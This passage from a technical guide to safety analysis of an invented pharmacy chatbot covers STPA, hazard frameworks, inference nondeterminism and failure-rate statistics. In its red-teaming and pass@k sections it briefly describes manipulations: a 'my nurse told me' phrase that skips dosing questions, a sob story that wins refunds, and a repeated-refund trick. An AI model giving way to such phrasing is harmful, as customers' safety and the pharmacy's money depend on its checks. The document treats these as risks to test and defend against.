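- H2: the pharmacy pays a refund that it doesn't owe (L2).

Next comes the control structure, which sets out who or what gives commands and what information comes back:

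| Controller | Commands | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Replaces or adjusts the model | Complaints from the pharmacy and other clients |
| Pharmacy managers | Write the instructions; set limits on refunds | Complaints; a weekly sample of conversations |
| Assistant | Gives doses; refers customers to a pharmacist; orders refunds | Customers' messages; the refund tool's confirmation |
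| Customer | Takes the medicine or gives it to someone | Symptoms |

The analyst then takes each command and asks when it would be unsafe. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, use a checklist of six possibilities: the command is absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped too early. Two results for the assistant might be:

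**In unsafe control action 1, the assistant quotes the leaflet's dose of paracetamol to a customer who is already taking another product that contains it (H1).** Many cold and flu drinks contain paracetamol. An adult who takes the full daily allowance as tablets and again as sachets gets twice the maximum. The customer is in danger even though all six of the pharmacy's statements hold. The leaflet is correct, the assistant quotes it word for word, and the customer has given the product, strength and age.

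This could happen in several ways. The customer may not think of a hot lemon drink as medicine, and the assistant has no instruction to ask. Or the customer may have mentioned the drink by its brand name twenty messages ago, and the model connects it with paracetamol only in some runs. The managers' weekly review compares each quoted dose with the leaflet and marks the answer as correct, so the managers never hear of the problem.

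Each scenario suggests a constraint. The assistant must ask what else the person has taken in the past 24 hours, giving cold and flu drinks as an example, before it quotes a dose of paracetamol. Ordinary software must check every product named in the conversation against a list of ingredients. Reviewers must judge an answer against both the leaflet and everything the customer wrote.

**Unsafe control action 2: the assistant orders a refund while an earlier refund for the same order is still pending (H2).** The FMEA entry in the first section, "refund tool sends the payment twice", describes a fault in the tool. Here the tool works correctly and carries out two separate commands. This could happen if the tool confirms a payment only when the bank has finished, and after two minutes the customer writes, "Nothing's come through, can you try again?" That could mean "check again" or "pay again".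 The customer may also open a new conversation, in which the assistant has no record of the first refund. If someone explains on a forum how to get a second refund this way, thousands of people can do the same by the evening.

The tool must report a pending payment at once, and it must reject a second refund for the same order number, whatever the assistant requests. Programmers can write both constraints into conventional code and test them in the usual way. The constraint about asking what else the customer has taken is harder to enforce, because the model may ask in most conversations but not in others. The pharmacy can use STPA to identify that behaviour as something to test, but not to predict the result.

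### Three STPA case studies

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence on using STPA with machine learning. It applies STPA to three systems: a Dutch statistical model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian project in which software learns to adjust a diabetic patient's insulin, and image generators that artists use to sketch storyboards. The researchers prepared for the sepsis case with one meeting and a published article. For the image generators, the lead author held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people.

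The four steps needed few changes. The researchers added to the list of losses because the image generators threatened creativity and diversity rather than anyone's life. They drew nine control diagrams covering development as well as use, and many of the controllers were people or teams. They sorted the unsafe control actions into malfunctions, poor design decisions or misuse, and failures of communication. A recurring scenario across the cases was that the team building a model had no feedback loop with the people who had collected its data.

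In the sepsis case, the order of control depended on hospital policy. Doctors control the system if they may ignore its alarm, but the system constrains them if the hospital requires them to act on it. Examining the model alone would not reveal this difference.

Rismani and colleagues had more trouble with the model itself, because developers control its data and architecture but not what it learns. This limits how well anyone can draw a system boundary around it. They also acknowledge that describing every relationship as control and feedback leaves out things like joint decisions, and that the result depends on the analysts' values, expertise and time. The lead author carried out the analyses, and the team checked them against the literature and with experts, but didn't compare the results with those of another method or with later accidents. The case studies show that STPA can be used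 on AI and produces sensible findings, but not that it finds more than FMEA or a good brainstorming session would.

### Starting from the model's abilities

*A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022), which Khlaaf worked on at OpenAI, examined Codex, an early model that wrote program code. Assessors normally have some idea of what a system can do before they ask how it might cause harm. Khlaaf's team didn't, so they tested the model's abilities first. Codex coped with relationships between two or three variables but struggled with four or more, and changing one important word in a request could turn a correct program into an incorrect one.

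The team then rated hazards with the same letters for likelihood as the American standard, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). They lacked the data for numerical probabilities, so they chose the letters by judgement, with the test results as a guide. They also widened the definitions of severity to include manipulation and discrimination. Their published sample has three entries:

| Hazard | Before controls | Main controls | After controls |
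|---|---|---|---|
| Codex helps hostile groups build weapons or other safety-critical systems | 1E | Limits on the rate of use and on some kinds of code | 3E |
| Codex writes code with biased assumptions | 2B | Usage policies, blocked outputs, better data | 2C |
| Codex adds further bugs to code that already has some | 2B | Code-checking tools, further training | 2C |

Under the team's rules, 2B meant "stop operations" and 2C left the decision to senior management. Moving the rating by one letter, which was a matter of judgement, therefore decided whether the product could stay open. The weapons entry was rated E because Codex could handle only narrow, tightly specified tasks. Later coding models passed that limit, so the old rating would be wrong for them even if the method had been applied correctly. The team foresaw this and listed continuous evaluation of the model's abilities as a check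 on that entry.

Wisakanto and colleagues also start from abilities, but trace their effects much further into society. Their framework sorts the "aspects" of an AI system into four categories: its capabilities, its specialised knowledge, its affordances (the inputs, tools and surroundings that let it act), and the areas of life it affects. Assessors take one aspect at a time and ask what harm would follow if it were as strong as possible while the others stayed the same. They consider harm both from the system's errors and from what it does well, then examine how aspects combine.

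The next step is to model a risk pathway, the chain that leads from an aspect to a harm. In the invented pharmacy, the aspects might be the capability to write fluently and confidently, knowledge of medicines, and the affordance of private conversations with no pharmacist present. The assessor can work forwards, following a wrong dose from one customer to the relatives who receive a screenshot of it. The assessor can also work backwards, imagining that a hundred customers have been poisoned in one week and asking what must have happened and how quickly anybody at the pharmacy would notice.

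Assessors give each pathway a broad band for likelihood and another for severity, often spanning a factor of ten, and record their assumptions at each step. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that nobody can list every hazard, and they deliberately favour breadth over precision. Their main concern is harm to society from general-purpose systems, so the framework seems to suit the pharmacy's supplier better than the pharmacy. The pharmacy could still usefully borrow the framework's question about what the system does well, since a very persuasive assistant might keep a seriously ill customer chatting when they ought to be on their way to hospital.

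### Attackers and ordinary customers

Khlaaf also objects to relying on methods from computer security, which protect a system from hostile surroundings, whereas safety work protects people from the system. Threat modelling suits a malicious document with hidden instructions, but it is a poor fit for a parent's unclear question, because the parent isn't attacking anything. Khlaaf adds that the scoring schemes security analysts use to rank threats give subjective results and rate individual vulnerabilities rather than the design. Threat modelling therefore belongs inside a wider safety analysis, which can treat a threat as one kind of hazard. The objection applies less to Microsoft's newer guidance, which also covers accidental misuse and overreliance.

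Critics of red teaming mostly object to what the name implies. In computer security, a red team stages a realistic attack to test whether an organisation can detect and respond to it. AI developers use the term for probing a model for harmful outputs, which they try to train away. Khlaaf would call this boundary testing or stress testing, and warns that the borrowed name may give a false sense of assurance. The pharmacy's testers might discover that the assistant gives a dose without the usual questions when a user says "my nurse told me to double-check", but they would not learn whether staff would notice a hundred people using that sentence.

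Probing is still worth doing, because one successful attack proves that the system can fail. Finding no successful attack is much weaker evidence that it can't. The testers have tried only some wordings, and because the model samples its outputs, an attack that failed ten times may work on the eleventh.

The invented pharmacy could reasonably use STPA for the whole service, FMEA for the refund tool and the leaflet database, and threat modelling for every place where outside text enters. Red teamers could then attack the resulting constraints. A smaller company that can do only one of these might begin with the control structure table, which shows where feedback is missing before anyone has tested the model.

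### What reported incidents suggest

A model can also pass its tests and still be involved in harm. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, studied 499 incidents from two public databases. Two of the researchers classified the causes of each incident and could assign more than one. Causes related to use appeared in 301 incidents, compared with 118 for development and evaluation, 112 for design, and nine for how a company released its product. Malicious use accounted for 198, many of them involving deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video of real people). Most of the incidents harmed people who hadn't been using the system.

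An analysis of the model alone would have missed much of this. In several court cases, a chatbot invented information and a lawyer submitted it without checking. The researchers recorded both the invention and the improper use as necessary causes of the harm. A benchmark can measure how often the model invents things, but finding the improper use requires looking at how lawyers work.

The pharmacy would be unwise to neglect the model, because these figures don't show that 60% of its risk lies in how customers use the assistant. Deepfakes attract journalists, while companies have little incentive to report faults they find in their own products, so the databases probably exaggerate the share of causes related to use. They also record single events and tend to miss harms that build up slowly. The causes differ by product too. Invented information was a prevalent cause for systems that produce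 text, whereas malicious use dominated for images, audio and video.

The finding about bystanders is easier to apply. The losses in the STPA above already cover people in the customer's care, but not someone whose former partner impersonates them to find out what medicines they take. The analyst should add loss of privacy to the list and go through the commands again.

### Language models as hazard analysts

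Much of this work is going through long checklists, which a language model can do cheaply. Hong and colleagues tried GPT-4o on an STPA of a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. They identified 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards for 20 stakeholder groups. The model could analyse all the losses in a few minutes for less than $2. With a person supervising, it then merged the hazards into 50 and helped suggest 10 to 15 possible controls for each.

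The researchers say they wouldn't have anticipated some of these hazards, such as recommending a trail in dangerous conditions. But they chose three others for the rest of the demonstration: poor personalisation, the lack of a monitoring dashboard, and the lack of a way to withdraw consent. It was only an illustration, but it shows that whoever reads a long list must still choose the priorities. Hong and colleagues also conclude that people must judge severity and decide where to focus, and they worry that developers with no safety training may carry out a superficial analysis.

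Nobody can tell from this trial what GPT-4o missed, because the researchers had no expert's list to compare with its output. The earlier water heater study by Diemert and Weber has a similar gap, since it rated only the replies ChatGPT gave. The pharmacy could roughly estimate how many hazards were missed, using a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose its pharmacists list 40 hazards, a model working separately lists 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The model has found half of the pharmacists' hazards. If it finds half of all hazards, there are about 100 in total, and 30 are on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because obvious hazards are likely to appear on both lists and obscure ones on neither.

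Using a different supplier's model for the analysis would also make sense. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that AI agents built on similar models can share weaknesses. If the pharmacy assistant doesn't connect a lemon drink with paracetamol, an analyst built on the same model may miss the link too.

### The comparison with human operators

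An experienced safety engineer might find this much concern a little odd, since people are also variable and speak ambiguously. Hospitals and airlines have long managed that risk with checklists, second checks and limits on what each person may do.

Some of that experience should carry over. Reid and colleagues suggest that clear roles, permissions, oversight and rules for communication could help manage AI agents. The refund constraint above is an example, since a shop might also stop a junior employee from paying the same customer twice.

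They see accountability as the crucial difference. A pharmacist can lose a licence and so has a strong reason to be careful, whereas an AI agent isn't accountable for what it does. They also expect managers to need different skills, including a good knowledge of how the system can fail.

Second checks may also work less well when a model does the checking. Suppose a pharmacist misses one wrong dose in 100, and a colleague who checks independently also misses one in 100. Together they miss one in 10,000. Now suppose two copies of one model replace them, and each copy alone also misses one in 100. A diagram of the process would look the same. But if the second copy misses half of the errors that the first one missed, the pair misses one in 200, which is fifty times as many as the two people missed.

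Analysts also know when to expect human error, for example at the end of a long shift or when two packets look alike. A model doesn't get tired, but it may make mistakes because of things that hardly affect a person, as some models did with the reworded medical cases in the previous section.

Methods for managing human error may still work with models. Reid and colleagues discuss the question only briefly and leave it to future research. In one respect, the assistant should be easier to manage than a person. The pharmacy can run it through 10,000 practice conversations before any customer uses it, change a sentence in its instructions, and run the same conversations again.

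## Why the same input can give different outputs

When the hypothetical pharmacy changes one sentence in the assistant's instructions and reruns its practice conversations, some of the answers come out differently. The analyst can't attribute every difference to the new sentence, because some answers would have changed even with the old one. Answers can vary under the same instructions for several reasons, and the pharmacy controls only a few of them.

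### The random draw

The probabilities from which the software draws each token start out as scores, called logits. The softmax formula converts them:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, the sum covers the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting that operators can often choose. A low temperature exaggerates the differences between scores and a high one flattens them. Say that only three tokens can follow "take one tablet every", with these invented scores:

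| Token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eight | 5.0 | 99.95% | 97.06% | 80.48% |
| two | 1.1 | 0.04% | 1.96% | 11.45% |
| twelve | 0.4 | 0.01% | 0.98% | 8.07% |

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are close to those in the first section's example. At 0.5, about four customers in 10,000 read "two", and at 2, more than one in ten do.

At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the highest-scoring token every time. That removes the error in this example. But if the model gave "two" the highest score, every customer would get the wrong interval at a temperature of zero, whereas some would get the right one at a higher temperature.

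Operators can also keep the random draw but make it repeatable. A computer's random numbers usually come from a formula that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed produces the same numbers. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, an open-source program for running language models on a server, accepts a seed with each request. SGLang uses the seed to compute a random adjustment to each token's score, then picks the token with the highest total. The same input and seed always give the same token, as long as the model's scores are also the same.

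### Rounding

The scores can differ slightly from run to run because computers round the results of calculations. A floating-point number, the usual format for such calculations, keeps a fixed number of significant digits. With three digits, 1,230 + 4 = 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. Adding the two fours first gives 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

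Real chips keep more digits but have the same problem. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives the example (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20. A computer evaluates this as 0, but gets 0.1 if it does the subtraction first. The lab also took eight numbers whose true sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different results.

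A model computes each token's score from very long sums, and rounding makes the result depend slightly on the order of addition. Usually this doesn't affect the text, because the change is far too small to lift a token that scores 1.1 above one that scores 5.0. But when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from different text.

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly answers to the same request drift apart. They ran 350 requests through a small Llama model one at a time, then again on a server handling several at once, and compared the two sets of 512-token answers. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and some answers matched throughout. After the first difference, most pairs differed again almost immediately.

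More precise arithmetic makes near-ties less likely to flip. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., 2025) describes a way to run a model that stores its parameters in 16 bits to save memory but does all calculations in 32 bits.

### Other people's requests

Thinking Machines Lab argues that the order of addition mostly doesn't change between runs because a graphics chip's (GPU's) many parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order, although that is a common explanation. When the lab repeated the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the result was identical every time.

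The lab traces the variation to the batch size, which is the number of requests the server handles together. Kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, use different methods depending on the amount of work. With a large batch, each core can compute whole sums. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum across several cores and combine the results at the end, which changes the rounding. A customer of the invented pharmacy could therefore get a different answer on a busy Monday morning than at 3 a.m., and requests from the supplier's other clients also affect the batch size.

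Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. It got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". When the lab switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

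The lab measured how much the fix slowed a smaller model. Generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the normal software, 55 with the first version of the fix, and 42 with an improved version, which is still about 60% longer than normal.

The figure of 80 comes from one prompt and one model, so it isn't a general rate. It counts different wordings rather than mistakes, and both birthplaces are correct because Queens is part of New York City. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a figure that is more worrying for a risk analyst. With the random draw again turned off, changing only the load on the server changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%.

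Mixture-of-experts models add another possible source of variation. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. If two experts are almost tied, a rounding difference might send the token to a different one, which could change the scores by more than rounding alone would. Some designs also limit how many tokens from a batch each expert accepts. If an expert is full, the token is sent to another expert or skips that step, so the result depends on other users' requests in the same batch. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a commercial chatbot works this way.

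Routing doesn't make variation inevitable, though. Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model, and the fix made its answers identical. Xin and colleagues also checked 18 kernel settings for a smaller mixture-of-experts model. The server normally chooses among these settings according to the number of tokens in the batch, but all 18 gave exactly the same results as the fixed setting that SGLang uses for repeatable output.

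### The price of identical answers

Engineers have since considerably reduced the slowdown caused by making outputs deterministic. LMSYS reported an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang's deterministic mode and recommended the mode mainly for debugging. In tests of 50 trials each, normal mode produced up to 18 distinct outputs, while deterministic mode produced only one in every test.

Gond and colleagues found that a single request needing a repeatable answer could slow down a whole batch. Their server produced 931 tokens a second for 11 ordinary requests, but only about 415 when one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, because the whole batch then had to use slower kernels. They proposed generating all text with the faster kernels, then recomputing the tokens of only those requests that need repeatability, in batches of a fixed size. If any token differs, the server goes back to the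 last one that matched. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to controlled sizes, and reports 15% to 324% more output than with fully batch-invariant software. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, claims batch-invariant kernels with minimal loss of speed. Xin and colleagues reported that their system's latency was 1.04 to 1.17 times that of ordinary settings, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing deterministic modes.

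Developers made these measurements on their own systems, with different models and workloads, so the results can't be used to rank them. But they suggest that speed is becoming a weaker reason to accept variation.

A setting labelled "deterministic" also needs checking. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared models' raw scores while varying the batch, the way the server divided up the prompt, and its reuse of earlier calculations. For Llama-3.1-8B, the batch-invariant mode of vLLM, another open-source server program, produced matching scores in all 784 comparisons. For Gemma3-4B, the deterministic modes of both vLLM and SGLang showed mismatches in every category. Different scores don't always lead to different words, and the paper doesn't call these mismatches bugs. vLLM's mode is still in beta, and its documentation, *Batch Invariance*, doesn't include Gemma 3 in the list of models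 on which the developers have verified it. An operator should check that list before relying on the mode.

### What the supplier changes

All of this helps a company that runs an open model on its own machines, but the hypothetical pharmacy rents its model from a supplier and can't configure the supplier's servers.

Suppliers have offered partial substitutes for determinism. A 2023 OpenAI guide describes a seed setting that makes a "best effort" at repeatable answers. It also describes a fingerprint, a code that changes when OpenAI updates its servers' configuration, perhaps a few times a year. Answers may still differ even when the seed and fingerprint both match, and Microsoft, which offered the same setting on its Azure cloud service, warns that some variation is "not uncommon". A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, reports that one of the company's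 interfaces now marks the seed as obsolete and that a newer interface lacks it.

Customers may be losing control over temperature as well. According to OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting. An analyst would therefore be wrong to assume that setting it to zero turns off the random draw.

The supplier may also change a model's behaviour without changing its name. In Anthropic's *Release notes* for 3 November 2026, the company announced that text from three existing models now carries a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies text as machine-generated. It added that text from one of them might lack the watermark when a request sets its own temperature, which suggests that the watermark affects how the software chooses tokens. This change was at least public. A client would find an unannounced one much harder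 to distinguish from ordinary variation, and without a fingerprint might only notice that a familiar test had started to fail. (How often a supplier's updates should trigger a new analysis is a matter for a later section.)

### What the customer's message leaves out

Sometimes the question is the same but the rest of the input has changed. A customer of the invented pharmacy may type an identical question on Tuesday and Wednesday, but in between the pharmacy has replaced a leaflet, the bank has confirmed a refund, or the assistant has saved a note that the customer is allergic to penicillin. The model receives this new information along with the question. A different answer would then be acceptable even from deterministic software, and in the case of the allergy it would be needed.

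These surroundings can change in the middle of a conversation. An agent is a model that works through a task by repeatedly choosing an action, carrying it out with a tool and reading the result. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI began letting developers replace an agent's tools during a running session. It also made background compaction the default. This feature shortens the earlier conversation while the agent continues to work. If the shortened version is ready one step earlier in one run than in another, the model may see different text at that step. An optional feature gives the model regular reminders of the current time, so no two runs have quite the same input.

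*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for the UK's nuclear regulator, considers the extreme case of a system that keeps learning while in use. The system's developers would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour is safe. Adelard considers this infeasible in most cases, so the report generally assumes that training stops before deployment. The invented pharmacy assistant's model doesn't learn from its customers, but its saved notes and leaflet database do change, so the analyst should at least decide who or what may change them.

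### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Determinism means that the same complete input, with the system in the same starting state, always gives the same output. Qin and colleagues' strict definition for language models requires every run to produce exactly the same scores and tokens at each position it reaches when the model, its configuration, the prompt and the state of the random draw are all the same. They point out that deterministic output isn't necessarily correct. A system that always returned the same wrong dose would still meet the definition.

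A test is repeatable if running it again under the same conditions gives the same result, but testers can hold constant only the conditions they control. Thinking Machines Lab argues that an ordinary server is deterministic in one sense, because an identical set of requests from all its users would produce identical answers. The tester controls only one of those requests, so the test isn't repeatable. However, if a test checks only whether an answer names the right birthplace, all the Feynman answers might pass, and the result would then repeat even though the wording didn't.

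A system is robust if small changes to the input don't change the answer in any way that matters. Robustness requires different tests from repeatability. Suppose the invented pharmacy's supplier makes the assistant fully deterministic. A tester asks, "Can I give my son another spoonful?" 1,000 times, and the assistant asks for the child's age and the product every time. Then a real parent writes, "Can I give my son one more spoonful?" and the assistant replies, "Yes, that's fine," as it will every time it receives that wording. The tester missed this because all 1,000 trials used the same wording. As an earlier section reported, rewording a question often changes whether a model answers it correctly, even with the random draw off.

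Predictability is the ability to tell what a system will do before it does it, and a deterministic system can still be hard to predict. A hash function, which turns any text into a short code, always gives the same code for the same text. But with a good hash function, changing one letter gives a completely different code, and nobody can guess the code without running the function. Nobody can predict a single toss of a fair coin either, but 10,000 tosses will almost certainly give between 4,800 and 5,200 heads. An insurer would find the coin much easier to deal with, and the invented pharmacy might also prefer an assistant whose answers vary but whose failure rate is known and low.

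Determinism can even disable a safeguard, such as the earlier idea of running every question twice and sending any disagreement to a pharmacist. A deterministic assistant gives the same answer both times, so the check never catches anything. The pharmacy would have to vary something on purpose, for instance by rewording the question or using another model.

### Errors over many steps

Variation in a model's output can matter in more ways when an agent acts on that output. "Queens" and "New York City" are equally good in a biography, but if the agent then searches a database for the place name, the two searches may return different records and lead to different actions. Microsoft warns about failures that spread between components but gives no measurement of how fast they build up.

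If each step succeeds with probability p and errors are independent, the probability of completing n steps without an error is p^n. Suppose the invented pharmacy builds an agent that takes 200 steps to go through a day's prescriptions, checking stock and drafting messages. With 99.9% success per step, it would get through the day without an error about 82% of the time (0.999^200). With 99% success per step, that falls to about 13%. To finish 99% of days without an error, the agent could make only about one error in 20,000 steps.

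Assuming that errors are independent can overstate or understate the risk. Suppose the average is still 99.9% per step, but all the errors come from the 1% of jobs that involve handwritten prescriptions, where one step in ten goes wrong. Then 99% of jobs finish without an error, and the rest almost never do. An analyst who multiplied the average would expect errors to be spread thinly over all jobs, and might miss that one kind of job almost always fails.

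Alternatively, the agent may become less reliable as its history grows longer. If the error rate doubles to 0.2% for the second hundred steps, the share of jobs without an error falls from 82% to 74%. A success rate measured on short tasks would not show this.

An early mistake can also cause later ones. If the agent reads the wrong customer's record at step 3, every later step may be correct in itself but apply to the wrong person. This doesn't change the 82% of jobs that have no errors, but it makes the other 18% worse. Checks can prevent some errors from doing harm. If ordinary software detects nine out of ten errors and the agent then corrects them, about 98% of jobs finish with no uncorrected error. For the invented pharmacy, adding such checks is probably easier than making the model ten times more reliable.

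### What to fix, log and leave variable

The analyst at the invented pharmacy can't remove all this variation, but can make sure that somebody is able to investigate a failure afterwards. Microsoft recommends logging prompts and context, recording which component took each action, and flagging when untrusted data influenced an output. For the pharmacy assistant, that could mean:

| Source of variation | Fix | Log for every reply |
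|---|---|---|
| Random draw | Temperature and similar settings, if the supplier allows it | The settings, any seed, and the complete reply |
| Model and servers | A dated version of the model, if the supplier offers one | The version, any fingerprint, the supplier's request number and the time |
| Instructions | Numbered versions, with no edits outside them | The exact text that the model received, including any shortened history |
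| Leaflets | A numbered version of the database | The passage that the software looked up |
| Tools | The list of tools and what each may do | Every command, and what the tool returned |
| Memory | What the assistant may save, and for how long | The saved notes that went into the conversation |

The logs will contain people's medical details, so the pharmacy also has to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

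Tests should include the variation that occurs in service. If customers get answers at a temperature of 1, tests at zero measure different behavior from what customers see. Testers should also use many wordings and run some tests at busy times and others at quiet ones. To find out whether a new instruction caused a particular change, they should keep everything else as constant as they can.

Suppose a customer complains that the assistant told her to take a tablet every two hours. The analyst sends the logged input to the model 1,000 times. Any tools must return their recorded results, because running them again could issue real refunds. If about 20 of the replies contain "two", the random draw is the likely cause, and about one in 50 customers with exactly that input would get the same mistake. If nearly all of the replies contain it, the model reliably gets this input wrong, and the analyst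 can change the instructions or the leaflet passage, one at a time, to see which affects the answer.

If none of the replies contains "two", the error may be too rare to appear in 1,000 runs (the next section covers how many runs are enough), or the supplier may have changed something since. A different version or fingerprint in the log would suggest a change by the supplier. Even if the analyst never reproduces the error, the log still records what the customer read, which a pharmacist needs to know before phoning her.

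## Measuring a failure rate from repeated runs and disputed judgments

Suppose the analyst at the hypothetical pharmacy replays the customer's logged conversation 1,000 times and never sees the two-hour interval again. The error could still occur, because a system that fails once in 1,000 runs on average would get through 1,000 runs without failing 37% of the time. But the analyst can work out how high the failure rate could be before 1,000 runs without a failure would be surprising.

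### What a clean test can show

The standard tool is the binomial model, which treats each run as an independent trial that fails with the same probability p. The chance of exactly k failures in n runs is

P(k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

The probability of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n, where p is the failure rate. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability is 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a value very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

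A thousand clean runs therefore show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%, and 3,000 clean runs that it is probably below 0.1%. At the pharmacy's volume, that could still mean 2,000 failures a month. The testers would need 300,000 clean runs to support a claim that the rate is below one in 100,000. These figures are upper bounds, and the actual rate could be lower. After 3,000 clean runs, it might be zero or it might be 0.05%, since a system with a 0.05% failure rate would get through 3,000 runs without a failure 22% of the time.

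One failure in the 3,000 runs raises the bound to about 0.16%. The testers would then need about 4,700 runs in total, with no second failure, to lower it to 0.1%. They also have to report every run. If they blame the failure on a bad setting, discard that batch, and report only the next clean one, the bound they publish is too low.

When there are some failures, analysts usually want an interval with two ends. The most common formula takes the observed failure share, p̂, and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, where

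SE = √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

This interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which the averages of large samples follow a bell curve. If no run fails, p̂ and the standard error are both zero, so the interval has no width. Even three runs without a failure would then seem to show that the assistant never fails.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t use the CLT in LLM evals*, simulated 80,000 small tests of 3 to 100 questions with known success rates. The usual intervals contained the true rate much less often than they should have. The researchers recommend using the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval instead, either of which takes a line or two of code. A third option, the exact or Clopper-Pearson interval, is safe but somewhat wider than necessary.

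"Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints" warns against using the usual confidence interval formula, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), for small tests. The formula is also unreliable in larger tests when failures are rare. For three failures in 3,000 runs, it gives a 95% interval from slightly below zero to 0.21%, while the exact interval is 0.02% to 0.29%. The formula does badly here because there are only three failures, even though there are 3,000 runs.

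Reporting any interval would improve on common practice. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* reports that only 16% of 445 benchmark papers ran any statistical test, and that published error bars are often unlabeled. A reader who mistakes a bar of one standard error for a 95% interval will think the result is about twice as precise as it is.

### Three in ten and six in ten

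Small samples also matter when experts compare the most capable models. In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a simulated company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step attack, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, that would take people an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) completed it in 6 of 10 attempts.

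The observed success rate doubled, but the exact 95% intervals run from about 7% to 65% for the first checkpoint and from 26% to 88% for the second. If the 20 attempts, nine of them successful, were divided at random into two groups of ten, the successes would split at least as unevenly as six and three about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.37). These counts alone therefore don't establish that the second checkpoint is better or that the two are equally good. AISI would have needed between 40 and 50 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%.

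Evidence for an improvement has to come from other results. The newer checkpoint also finished a second simulated network, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes the April version of Mythos Preview as much stronger than an early version, though that assessment relies partly on AISI's own tests. An improvement is therefore likely, but its size is very uncertain.

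AISI's charts of these attacks shade the area between each model's worst and best run. Readers could easily mistake this for a confidence interval, but a confidence interval narrows with more runs, while the gap between worst and best can only stay the same or grow. Some models in the April chart had ten runs at the largest budget and others had five, so the widths of their shaded areas aren't comparable.

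### At least once, or every time

Whether three successes in ten is a lot depends on the question. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then over k attempts

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

chance of success every time = p^k

Benchmark reports often label these formulas pass@k and pass^k. For p = 0.3 and k = 10, pass@k is 97% and pass^k is about six in a million. Pass@k is the right formula for a dangerous ability, because an attacker with ten attempts needs only one to work, while pass^k is right for a safeguard, which has to work whenever someone depends on it.

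The invented pharmacy needs both. Suppose a certain sob story gets an undeserved refund in 5% of conversations. A customer who tries it 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one refund. Suppose also that the assistant gives the emergency number in 99% of the conversations in which a customer reports taking too many tablets. Over 100 such conversations, the chance that everyone gets the number is 37%.

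AISI partly allows for this by reporting the length of cyber task, in expert working time, that a model completes 80% of the time, as well as the more usual 50%. Even at 80%, a model would succeed ten times in a row only 11% of the time. AISI also states that Mythos Preview completed all six of its longest tasks on every attempt. In April, AISI had averaged five runs per model on similar tasks. If it used five runs here too, succeeding every time would still be compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%.

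The formulas also need the probability for one particular task, which can differ greatly from the average across tasks. The 5% success rate for refund stories might be an average over 100 stories, of which five always work and 95 never do. Repeating one of the 95 would then never work, but a customer who tries 20 different stories has a 68% chance of hitting at least one that works.

### Why related tests count for less

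The same problem can make the rule of three misleading. Suppose the pharmacy's 3,000 clean tests were 300 questions, each run ten times. If the assistant's errors depend mostly on the question, ten runs of one question provide little more information than a single run, and the upper bound on the failure rate is closer to 3/300, or 1%, than to 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

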